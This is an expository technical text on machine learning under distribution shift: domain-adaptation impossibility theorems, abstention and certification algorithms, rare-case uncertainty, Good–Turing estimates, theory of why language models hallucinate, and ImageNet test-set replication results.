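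A bank can learn D(θ) for a model by deploying it, so this limit is mostly practical. However, the bank learns only about the models it tries, and its customers bear any harm from the trials. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, but a recession would change the distribution even if the model stayed the same. Observing a few customers may not be enough to learn the distribution either. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In their worst case, the people the developer observes behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite.

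### Two impossibility theorems

The bound on deployment error guarantees success if training and deployment inputs are similar, as measured by the class of models (a small divergence d), and a single model does well on both (a small λ). Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that if only one of these conditions holds, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed, even if P(Y|X) stays the same (covariate shift) and the developer has plenty of unlabelled deployment inputs.

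An example with interleaved inputs shows that similar inputs are not enough. The training inputs are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99, all with label 0, and the deployment inputs are 0.00, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.98. The models are cut-offs, which predict 1 below some value and 0 above it. Two cut-offs disagree only on the interval between them, and the shares of the two sets that fall in any interval differ by at most 2 percentage points. The two distributions are therefore almost indistinguishable using this class of models.

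No input occurs in both the training and deployment sets, so covariate shift holds whatever the deployment labels are. They could all be 0, as in training, or all be 1. The learner receives the same data in either case, so it makes the same predictions, and its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%. In at least one case, it is therefore wrong at least half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

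In the other proof, the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and all the deployment inputs lie above 0.95. The training label is 1 up to 0.85, 0 from 0.85 to 0.95, and 1 above 0.95. The deployment inputs all share one unknown label.

- If that label is 1, a cut-off at 1 makes no errors in deployment and errs on 10% of the training data.
- If it is 0, a cut-off at 0.85 makes no errors in deployment and errs on 5% of the training data.

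Either way, some model performs well in both training and deployment. Interleaving the training and deployment inputs above 0.95 makes both possibilities consistent with covariate shift, so the learner again cannot tell which is true.

This construction also shows that weighting can increase error. Ordinary training selects the cut-off at 0.85 because that cut-off makes fewer errors on the training data. A method that reweights the training data to resemble the deployment inputs concentrates on the examples above 0.95, whose label is 1, and selects the cut-off at 1. Weighting reduces the error from 100% to 0% if the deployment label is 1, but raises it from 0% to 100% if the label is 0.

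These examples violate importance weighting's requirement that the training distribution cover every deployment case, but Ben-David and colleagues note that meeting it would not change the result. The training distribution could give every missing input some tiny probability, and a sample of realistic size would still contain none of them. Ben-David and Urner add, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, that the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This holds even under strong assumptions about how the two distributions relate, and even if some model in a small class is perfect in deployment. Photographs are an extreme case, because the same array of pixels practically never occurs twice.

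Real labels seldom alternate between neighbouring values. A blood test result of 0.42 usually means much the same as one of 0.43, and a developer who assumes this can rule out one of the two possibilities in each construction. Ben-David and colleagues accept that adaptation works in practice, but their theorems imply that some further assumption, such as similarity between neighbours, must explain its success. The researchers call for assumptions that an expert in the field could judge and that are strong enough to support a proof.

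### Cases with no counterpart in training

Assuming that neighbouring cases have similar labels does not help with cases that have no close neighbours in the training data. Suppose three kinds of case are entirely new, and each could have label 0 or 1. There are eight ways to label them, and all eight fit the training data. Whatever a model predicts, it is wrong about all three under one of the eight labellings, and its average error across the eight is 50%.

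In *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022) compare features learned from the training data with constant features, which ignore the input. They prove that for every deployment domain outside the training support where the learned features do better, there are many where they do strictly worse. They suggest this may explain why methods for generalising to unseen domains had struggled to beat ordinary training on standard benchmarks.

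This way of counting treats all possible worlds alike, though nobody believes they are equally likely. A self-driving car trained without any examples of moose should still brake for one. The argument shows only that the reason to brake has to come from assumptions built into the model or from additional data. Ruan and colleagues recommend additional data and point to CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million captioned pictures. Sketches and photographs of dogs tend to have similar captions, which connects the two domains. Training on such broad data reduces the number of new cases, but users who do not know what the data contained cannot tell which cases are new.

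### Training for the worst distribution in a set

A developer who cannot say which distribution the model will face may still be able to list candidates. Varshney and Alemzadeh let θ stand for whatever is uncertain about the distribution (not for the model's parameters, as in performative prediction). If R(h, θ) is the risk of model h and R\*(θ) is the risk of the best possible model for that θ, they propose choosing h to minimise either

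max over θ of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ)

or

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R\*(θ)].

The ratio corresponds to an engineer's safety factor, and the difference, called regret, corresponds to a safety margin. A simpler rule minimises the worst risk, max R(h, θ). However, a distribution on which every model does badly can determine the worst risk, whereas regret measures only how much a better choice of model would have reduced the risk.

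The answer depends on both the rule and the set. In the earlier example, Model 1 errs on 5% of group A and 30% of group B, and Model 2 errs on 4% of A and 38% of B. Suppose these are the only models available and the share of B in deployment could be anything from zero to some maximum. The table gives the worst risk in per cent and the worst regret in percentage points.

| Maximum share of B | Worst risk, Model 1 | Worst risk, Model 2 | Worst regret, Model 1 | Worst regret, Model 2 |
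|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 | 7.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 10.0 | 10.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 30.0 | 38.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |

Both rules select Model 2 when the maximum is 10% and Model 1 when it is 100%. At 20%, Model 1 has the lower worst risk but Model 2 has the lower worst regret, so the rules select different models.

Group-robust training applies the worst-risk rule to groups. The developer records which group each training example belongs to, and training repeatedly gives more weight to the group with the highest average loss. The aim is to minimise

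max over groups g of R_g(h),

where R_g is the risk within group g. The risk on any mix of groups is a weighted average of the group risks, so it cannot exceed the risk on the worst group. The method therefore protects against any change in the groups' proportions, provided that the cases within each group stay the same. It offers no such protection to a group that is absent from the training data or that nobody thought to record. Like importance weighting, it also has nothing to work with once a large network has zero loss on every training example.

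The main objection to all these methods is that someone must choose the set of distributions. A small set may leave out the one that occurs in deployment. A set of all possible distributions is useless because it includes one made up entirely of a single case the model gets wrong, which gives every imperfect model a worst-case risk of 100%.

Varshney and Alemzadeh also suggest limiting the harm to a protected group to 5/4 of the harm to everyone else. Their formula adds up the expected loss in each group without dividing by the group's size. If B is the protected group and makes up 10% of cases, Model 1 passes, because B contributes 3 points to the overall error rate and A contributes 4.5. Comparing the error rates within each group would reveal that someone in B is six times as likely to receive a wrong prediction.

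### Abstaining where the training data leave room for doubt

The impossibility theorems concern models that must answer every time. Goldwasser and colleagues let the model abstain, and obtain guarantees for arbitrary deployment cases, including those an adversary picks. The developer needs labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled deployment cases. A single rule from a known class of models must determine the right answers in both.

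Suppose the right answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" outside it. The training data contain "yes" answers from 40 to 60, and the nearest "no" answers are at 30 and 70. The answer must then be "yes" for 50 and "no" for 80. For 35 or 65 it could be either, so the model abstains.

The algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other classes of models:

1. Train a model h that makes as few errors as possible on the training examples. Since the true rule belongs to the class, h makes none.
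2. Search the class for a rival model that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the deployment batch, counting only cases that the algorithm has not yet rejected.
3. If there is such a rival, reject every case on which it disagrees with h, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop. Use h for all remaining cases.

The search in step 2 can use an ordinary training procedure. The developer builds an artificial dataset containing each of the n training examples n + 1 times, labeled with h's answer, and each remaining deployment case once, labeled with the opposite answer. The model with the fewest errors on this dataset is the best rival. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

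The proof of low error relies on the true rule agreeing with h on all the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the remaining batch, the true rule would therefore qualify as a rival, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it will seldom reject new cases from the training distribution.

For n training examples and n deployment cases, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model errs on at most 2ε\* of deployment cases and rejects at most ε\* of cases from the training distribution, where

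ε\* = √(8d · ln(2n) / n) + 8 · ln(16/δ) / n

Here d is the VC dimension of the class, not the divergence in the bound on deployment error. It is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible combination, which is 1 for cut-offs and 2 for intervals. For intervals and δ = 1%, the error limit is about 26% with a sample of 10,000 and about 3% with a million. These are worst-case figures, and the actual error may be much lower. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled cases. Halving the guaranteed limit therefore takes about four times as many training examples, compared with about twice as many when there is no shift.

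The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all deployment cases, including rejected ones. If the limit is 3% and the model rejects 90% of cases, up to 30% of its answers could be wrong. The model's rejection rate can be higher on deployment cases than on training cases by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of cases. If the distributions do not overlap, the model may reject every deployment case.

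The unlabelled deployment cases are essential because a single odd case close to the training data looks harmless, but a thousand similar ones are suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a related algorithm, which does not use training labels, on handwritten letters. In one test, an adversary repeated letters that the classifier got wrong. In another, the deployment data included capitals, but the training set had only lower-case letters. Most of the letters the algorithm rejected were adversarial or capitals, and it achieved high accuracy on the rest.

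The assumptions are restrictive. The proof requires the labeling rule to stay the same, so it does not cover concept shift. If even the best model in the class errs on a share η of cases in both training and deployment, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. For an η of 1%, that limit is on the order of 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using their method when the training data underrepresent some people, since the rejections may fall mainly on them. They would rather collect more diverse data in that case, or not use machine learning at all.

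### Certifying the whole deployment set

In testable learning, the learner accepts or rejects the deployment data as a whole. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) requires the learner to be sound and complete. Soundness means that if the learner accepts, its model has error at most ε in deployment, with high probability. A learner could be sound by rejecting everything, so completeness requires that if the deployment inputs follow the training distribution, the learner accepts with high probability.

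One test uses regions of disagreement. For a linear classifier, the training data determine the dividing line only to within some margin, so answers are uncertain only in a narrow zone. The learner accepts the deployment data if few cases fall in this zone. The other main test compares moments, which are the averages of features and of products of up to k features. If the deployment moments are close enough to those of the training distribution, the learner fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and predicts using its sign. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. When the moments match closely, two polynomials that nearly agree in training must also nearly agree in deployment.

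These methods run efficiently for several simple classes, including linear classifiers and decision trees, but the proofs require training inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal distribution, and medical images do not. For some other classes, such as convex regions, Klivans and colleagues proved that certification takes far longer than ordinary learning. When no model in the class is perfect on both the training and deployment data, no test of this kind can guarantee an error below the order of λ, which cannot be measured.

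The moment test may reject an entire dataset because of a tiny, harmless shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) addresses this by removing outliers. The algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger in the deployment data than in the training distribution. Cases where the polynomial takes extreme values are almost all outliers, so the algorithm can discard them without losing many ordinary cases. The resulting tests accept shifts with a total variation distance on the order of ε. The same technique makes case-by-case abstention efficient for normally distributed training inputs. The running time of every previously known method grew exponentially with some power of the number of features, even for linear classifiers.

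### Adversarial cases in a stream

Both approaches assume a clean training set and a large batch of deployment cases. A content filter may instead have to learn from a stream that mixes genuine and adversarial cases. Edelman and Goel (2026) study this setting over T rounds in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*. In each round the learner receives a case, predicts its label or abstains, and is then told the correct label but not whether the case was genuine. Its total error is the number of wrong predictions plus the number of abstentions on genuine cases. Abstentions on adversarial cases are not counted.

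If the learner knows the distribution of genuine cases, its total error need only grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. Edelman and Goel proved that if the learner doesn't know the distribution, the error can grow with √T, even for a class with a VC dimension of 1. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of T is about 14, though the actual totals also depend on constants.

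Their construction shows where the difference comes from. It divides 10,000 rounds into 100 blocks of 100. Each block draws at random from 100 kinds of case that are new to the learner, exactly one of which is positive. One block is genuine and an adversary produces the other 99, but all the blocks look alike. A learner that always abstains is penalized for the 100 rounds of the genuine block. A learner that predicts "negative" until it has seen the positive kind makes a mistake in about 63 of the 100 blocks, since the positive kind never appears in the others. If the learner knew the genuine distribution, it could abstain in the 99 adversarial blocks without penalty and make at most one mistake in the genuine one.

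The comparison overstates what a developer would gain from ordinary knowledge of the distribution. The logarithmic result assumes that the learner can compute any property of the distribution exactly, and the obvious way to estimate the necessary properties would require a number of samples that grows as a power of T. Even with √T growth, the error per round still tends to zero, though this is least reassuring when there are few rounds or each mistake is grave.

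Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, show that learning without knowing the distribution is possible for every class with a finite VC dimension, provided the adversary fixes its cases in advance. With one setting of their algorithm, mistakes and wrongful abstentions both grow roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. They also prove that, for some classes and any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can force either about T^α mistakes or about T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions, so reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Over a million rounds, and leaving constants aside, a learner that keeps its mistakes below about 10 may have to abstain on about 100,000 genuine cases. They obtain similar guarantees for linear classifiers against an adversary that adapts to the learner, but leave open whether guarantees against such an adversary exist for every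 class with a finite VC dimension.

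## How sparse data create uncertainty about rare cases

Rare cases that are missing from the training data cause trouble even without a distribution shift. Importance weighting cannot help then, because every weight equals 1.

### How much a sample misses

Suppose one X-ray in 10,000 shows a certain rare condition. The chance that 10,000 independently drawn training images include no example of it is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or 37%. A developer needs about 30,000 images for a 95% chance of at least one example, and about 157,000 for a 95% chance of at least ten. Misreading every image that shows the condition would raise the test error rate by only 0.01 percentage points, but hospitals that run the model on a million images will see the condition about 100 times.

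Rare conditions can also add up. If there are 10,000 of them, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, together they appear in 10% of all images. A training sample of 10,000 images would miss about 90% of these conditions, so roughly 9% of the images in deployment would show a condition absent from training.

A combination of features can be rare even when each feature is common. Twenty yes-or-no features have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. If all are equally likely, a million samples miss about 39% of them, because many samples repeat earlier combinations. With 30 features, a million samples cover less than 0.1% of the combinations.

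In real data, some combinations are far more common than others. Suppose 1,000 of the 1,048,576 combinations account for half of all cases, and the rest share the other half equally. A million samples then miss about 62% of the less common combinations, but only 31% of new cases have a combination missing from the sample. Compared with an even distribution, the sample misses more combinations, but a new case is less likely to have one of them.

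### What fills the gaps

Where data are missing, inductive bias determines the prediction. The curves y = x and y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both pass through the training points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). At x = 1.5 they differ by only 0.375, but at x = 5 one gives 5 and the other 65. Multiplying the extra term by any constant c gives a curve that still passes through all three points and equals 5 + 60c at x = 5, so any prediction there is consistent with the data. A method that predicts 5 does so because it favours simple curves.

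A neural network's design also affects how it extrapolates beyond its training data. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) discusses ReLU networks, a common type whose output consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. With a single input, the pieces are straight lines, and the last one continues forever. Suppose such a network learns y = x² from examples up to x = 4, where its last piece has the correct value, 16, and the correct slope, 8. At x = 10 it outputs 16 + 8 × 6 = 64, but the correct answer is 100. A weather model whose training data omit the strongest storms also has to extrapolate to predict them, and those data cannot be used to check whether it does so correctly.

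Gaps between training points cause smaller errors. A straight line joining two points on y = x² that are h apart horizontally is off by at most h²/4, so halving the gap divides the error by four. But the number of straight pieces needed grows quickly with the number of features. For smooth functions of d features, keeping the error below ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/2) pieces. If ε is 0.01, that is about ten pieces for one feature and a million for six, and the network needs enough data to place them. Rocha and colleagues illustrated this by fitting y = x² with networks of a fixed size. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052. The networks used only slightly more joints between pieces, 12 instead of 10, and most of the improvement came from placing the joints better.

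Gaps in the training data affect the boundary a classifier draws between classes. In a well-sampled region, the boundary runs where the classes overlap, so a case close to it is ambiguous. In a region without data, Varshney and Alemzadeh point out, inductive bias alone may determine where the boundary runs, so a case's distance from it means little, which is one source of misleading confidence scores. A model that abstains only near its boundary will classify many rare cases that it has no basis for classifying, so Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend sending every rare combination of features to a person. Human review takes time, so a machine that must react within milliseconds can at best stop in a reasonable manner.

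### Uncertainty that grows with distance

Some methods keep track of all the curves that fit the data instead of choosing one. The Gaussian process, which Gruber and colleagues use as an example, starts from a prior, a probability distribution over functions that expresses what the developer expects before seeing any data. A formula called the kernel, k(x, x′), sets how strongly the function's values at two points go together. A common choice is

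k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

where the length scale ℓ determines how quickly the connection fades with distance. Before any data arrive, the variance is 1 everywhere. After one noiseless measurement at 0, the variance at x is

k(x, x) − k(x, 0)² / k(0, 0) = 1 − exp(−x²/ℓ²)

The variance is zero at the measured point and returns to 1 far from it. The kernel produces this pattern, which matches the intuition that a model should be less certain about cases unlike its training data. The table gives the variance after the same single measurement under three priors. The third uses a different kernel, exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/3)), which describes functions that repeat every 3 units.

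| Distance from the measurement | Length scale 1 | Length scale 3 | Repeats every 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.63 | 0 |

At a distance of 3, the first prior leaves the developer almost as uncertain as before the measurement, and the third leaves no uncertainty. The developer cannot tell from a single data point which prior is right. The formula for the variance does not include the measured value, so a surprising result leaves the variance unchanged unless the developer revises the kernel. Repeating the measurement does not help with distant cases either. Under the first prior, the variance at distance 3 would still be 0.9999 after a million more measurements at 0.

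### Estimating the probability of the unseen

The missing mass is the probability that the next case will be of a kind absent from the sample. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a way to estimate it from the sample itself. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of cases in the sample whose kind appears exactly once. If 60 of 1,000 patient records have a diagnosis that no other record shares, the estimated chance that the next patient has a diagnosis absent from the records is 6%.

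This works because a record removed at random from the 1,000 comes from the same distribution as the next patient, so it can stand in for that patient. The chance that its diagnosis is missing from the other 999 records is exactly 6%. In the example of 20 equally likely yes-or-no features, about 385,000 combinations appear exactly once in a million samples, so the estimate is 39%, which agrees with the share of combinations that the sample misses.

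*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) cites proofs that the estimate's error shrinks roughly as 1/√N for N samples, whatever the distribution. It also notes that in many kinds of data, a constant share of the distinct items appears only once, even as the dataset grows. More data may therefore keep revealing new kinds of cases for a long time.

The estimate gives the total probability of unseen kinds, but it doesn't identify them or measure how much harm an error on them would do. It also requires the developer to define what counts as a kind. Practically every photograph is unique, so if each exact image is its own kind, the estimate is about 100%, which is correct but useless. Grouping the photographs requires another assumption, about which differences matter, and the data may not show whether it is right.

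### Facts that appear once in the training text

Good–Turing estimates also help explain why language models state falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. A base model is one that has learned to imitate a large body of text but has had no further training. Kalai and colleagues proved that such a model can be expected to produce some hallucinations even if that text contains no errors.

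The proof compares generating statements with classifying them. Imagine a test that mixes valid statements from the training distribution with an equal number of false ones, chosen at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Let |V| be the number of possible valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. A language model assigns each statement a probability, so it can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues showed that

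rate of false statements ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to the accepted statements and the total that the training distribution assigns to them.

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies that the model generates falsehoods. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its 1/(2|E|) share of the test. If the classifier rejects valid statements, those statements have some total probability under the training distribution, and a calibrated model must give the same total to all the statements below the threshold. Each of these has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of the total, and the rest goes to falsehoods.

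If a person's birthday doesn't appear in the training data, a model might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The classifier then rejects every date, because 1/365 is just below its threshold of 1/364, and so it misclassifies the valid half of the test. This makes the lower bound on the model's error rate 2 × 50% − 1/364 = 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

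Nobody can list which birthdays a model has never seen, but Good–Turing estimates how often they will come up. Let s be the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. If every question has at least |E| wrong answers and there are N training examples, then with a probability of at least 99%

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose s is 20%, |E| is 364 and the model is calibrated, so δ is zero. The lower bound on the error rate is then about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million, and it approaches 19.5% as N grows. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that comes close to this bound, with an error rate of at most 20.1% for 100 million examples.

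The number of facts that appeared only once in the training data indicates how many other facts never appeared at all. A model may perfectly remember the facts that appeared once, so its errors need not concern them.

The result applies to a simplified setting:

- Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, so no pattern connects them.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
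- The training data contain no errors, and users ask questions with the same frequencies as in training.

Relaxing the second or third assumption should make errors more common, so if anything the bound would be too low. The first assumption limits the result to arbitrary facts. A model can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the comparison, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about such facts. The result also doesn't apply to facts that appear repeatedly in training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the later version of the 2025 paper published in *Nature*, gives the example of country capitals, which models rarely get wrong.

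Kalai and Vempala's theory does not account for every hallucination. They argue that most published articles appear several times in the training data, for instance on authors' web pages and in indexes, so the missing mass for article titles should be low. Yet models have been notorious for inventing titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

### How abstaining escapes the bound

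The bound contains the term δ, so it is weak for a badly calibrated model. For example, a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. If the training data always gave a date for the question, that model's δ would be 1 and the bound would fall below zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, accordingly lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

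Base models don't behave this way, because their training discourages it. The usual loss penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the text that occurred. If the model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling up their probabilities would reduce the loss, so training tends to push δ towards zero. Later training can make a model abstain more but leave it less well calibrated. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model was well calibrated, but the model was less so after further training.

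Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations on tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this scoring, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. If the tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded 75%.

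The *Nature* version reports an experiment on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. With this procedure, GPT-5's share of correct answers fell from 49% to 42%, but the reported scores imply that its share of wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14%. GPT-5 would therefore score worse on a leaderboard that ranked models only by correct answers.

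### Refinements from 2026

Kalai and Vempala's original proof did not settle whether enough data could remove the problem. They assumed that true statements are rare and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, their bound becomes uninformative as the dataset grows. To avoid this, they also had to assume that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency.

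Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, removed the need for it. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training data. If at most K statements are true and U statements are unseen, each unseen statement has at most a K/U chance of being true. A model that generates any unseen statement therefore has at least a 1 − K/U chance of giving some probability to a falsehood. They also proved that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

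hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate · (1 − K/(δU))

where δ is now the permitted chance that the bound fails. If K is 1,000, U is a million and δ is 5%, at least 98% of the probability on unseen statements falls on false ones. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula. More data can still reduce hallucinations if the model generates fewer new statements as a result, but in this framework only a model that never goes beyond its training data avoids them entirely.

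The framework defines a fact unusually, as any statement that the source of the training data could produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that could never appear there therefore counts as a hallucination. Das and Srivastava also ran a small experiment on simple models that predict each word from the previous few. They trained these models on 2,350 customer reviews, then asked people and larger language models whether each output could be a review. The rate of "no" answers closely tracked the innovation rate. But a text that could pass for a review may still be false, and Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relation holds for modern language models.

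Assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true excludes any useful inductive bias. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption because it leaves almost no room for a model to discover anything. The paper instead assumes that the training data make some unseen statements plausible, each with a probability of being true between α and β. If that probability is 10% for all of them, a model that generates such statements can expect one discovery for every nine falsehoods. The expected probability of a discovery is at most about β times the share of facts seen once, apart from terms for miscalibration and limited data. If that share is 20% and β is 50%, the limit is 10%.

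Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the relation in materials science and genomics by training language models on datasets with different shares of facts that appeared only once. Models trained on more of these facts consistently made more discoveries, measured as exact matches with results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. The link weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. A developer who removed all rare facts to prevent hallucinations might therefore also reduce the model's ability to suggest new facts.

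### Separating ignorance from chance

Many methods divide a prediction's uncertainty into an epistemic part, which more knowledge would reduce, and an aleatoric part, which would remain. A hospital could use this division to judge whether collecting more records of rare cases is worthwhile. There is some evidence that the division helps. Gruber and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues (2022) in which labelling the cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty improved models more than labelling random ones. Adding cases with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

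Gruber and colleagues nevertheless dispute that the two parts can be cleanly separated. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the recorded features, Var(Y|x), and all remaining uncertainty as epistemic. Recording another feature therefore moves the boundary between them, as in the earlier example of the die. Suppose a drug works for 90% of people with a certain gene variant and 10% of those without it, and half of all patients have the variant. Without a gene test, the success rate is 50% and the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With the test, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in each group. The test removes the other 0.16, which had looked like pure chance and which data on more untested patients would not have reduced.

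Leaving out a feature can also make outcomes look less random than they are for some people. If half of patients have the variant, and the drug works for everyone without it and for half of those with it, the overall success rate is 75% and the variance is 0.19. For a patient with the variant, the true variance is 0.25. Gruber and colleagues therefore argue that even with a sufficiently flexible model, such as a large neural network, epistemic uncertainty can come from missing or mismeasured features as well as from too few examples.

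Gruber and colleagues also argue that the two parts do not add up to the total, even in linear regression. The width of a prediction interval there is proportional to √(1 + v), where the 1 represents noise and v represents uncertainty about the fitted line, which is larger for cases far from the centre of the training data. If v is 0.44, noise alone gives a factor of 1, the line alone gives 0.66, and both together give 1.2 instead of 1.66. This objection is weaker than it may seem, because the variances do add. Gruber and colleagues write the expected squared error as Var(Y|x) plus the variance of the prediction across possible training sets plus the squared bias of the model.

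The greater obstacle is that computing these terms requires knowing the true relation between features and outcome, and sparse data make this harder. If only two patients share a rare combination of features, and one recovers while the other dies, the difference might be due to chance or to something nobody recorded. Measuring how much of the outcome is due to chance requires many similar cases, which are not available for rare combinations.

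### What the data determine

Rocha and colleagues argue that whether data settle a question depends on the class of hypotheses under consideration. For example, y = x is the only straight line or parabola that passes through (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), so if only those curves are considered, the value at x = 5 must be 5. If cubic curves are also allowed, the value could be any number.

One experiment used the function sin(x² + y²), with 1,200 training points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and test points at distances of 2.2 to 4. A program that searched through combinations of basic mathematical operations recovered the exact formula. The sine function repeats every 2π, so some points outside the training range have the same answers as points inside it. At a distance of 2.8, for example, x² + y² is 7.84, and subtracting 2π gives 1.56, which is within the training data's range of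 1 to 4.84 for x² + y². At a distance of 2.4, the sum is 5.76, and adding or subtracting multiples of 2π never brings it into that range. Because the function repeats, the training data therefore determine the answer at 2.8 but not at 2.4, even though 2.8 is farther from the data.

This repetition determined the answers for 56.3% of the test points, which were on average farther from the nearest training point (1.16) than the others (0.82). A rule that abstained far from the training data would thus have tended to abstain on the points whose answers were already known. An ensemble of six neural networks had an average error of more than 4 on both groups, even though the function's values stay between −1 and 1.

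The figure of 56.3% depends on the hypothesis class. If the developer assumes only that the function is smooth, the data determine none of the distant answers exactly. The data determine 56.3% of them if the developer assumes that the function repeats in x² + y² with a period of 2π, and all of them if the developer assumes that the recovered formula is correct.

The search succeeded because Rocha and colleagues had included sine among its operations. Without sine, the program returned a wrong formula, but the error on the training data was large enough to notice. The formula it found with sine fitted the data almost to the limit of the computer's precision, which is strong evidence that it was right. No known formula fits patients' outcomes that closely, and several hypotheses may fit them about equally well but disagree about the rare cases.

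## Experiments with image and tabular models on shifted test sets

When no formula gives the right answers outside the training data, researchers collect a second labelled test set that differs from the training data in a known way. They train a model, measure its accuracy on held-out cases from the original dataset, and then measure its accuracy on the second set. Many studies call the second set out-of-distribution because it comes from a different distribution, even if the training distribution could also have produced some of its cases.

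How far accuracy falls depends heavily on how the test data differ from the training data. The ImageNet network that Burns and Steinhardt tested scored 76% on the ordinary test images, 63% on a rebuilt version of the test set, 38% on corrupted images, and 7% on images with altered textures and styles.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid any shift by collecting new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 from the same sources and by the same procedures as the originals. They tested models from a decade of research, and every one did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, but its error rate nearly tripled.

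Chance cannot explain falls of this size, since the 95% margin of error for 10,000 images is at most about one point. Another suspect was overfitting to the old test images, because researchers had spent years tuning models to score well on them. If that were the cause, recent models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. They gained more. On ImageNet the results roughly follow

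new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

so each extra point on the old test brought about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this does not exclude overfitting that costs every model the same amount. They favour a different explanation, that the new images are slightly harder.

Their evidence comes from how ImageNet's makers filtered images. Paid workers looked at grids of pictures and marked those that showed a given object. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who marked it. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled candidates. The set with an average selection frequency of 0.73, close to the original's 0.71, produced the 12-point fall in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 3 points on the set with an average of 0.85 and rose by 2 points on the set with an average of 0.93. This one choice in cleaning the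 data therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks they tested that came after AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012.

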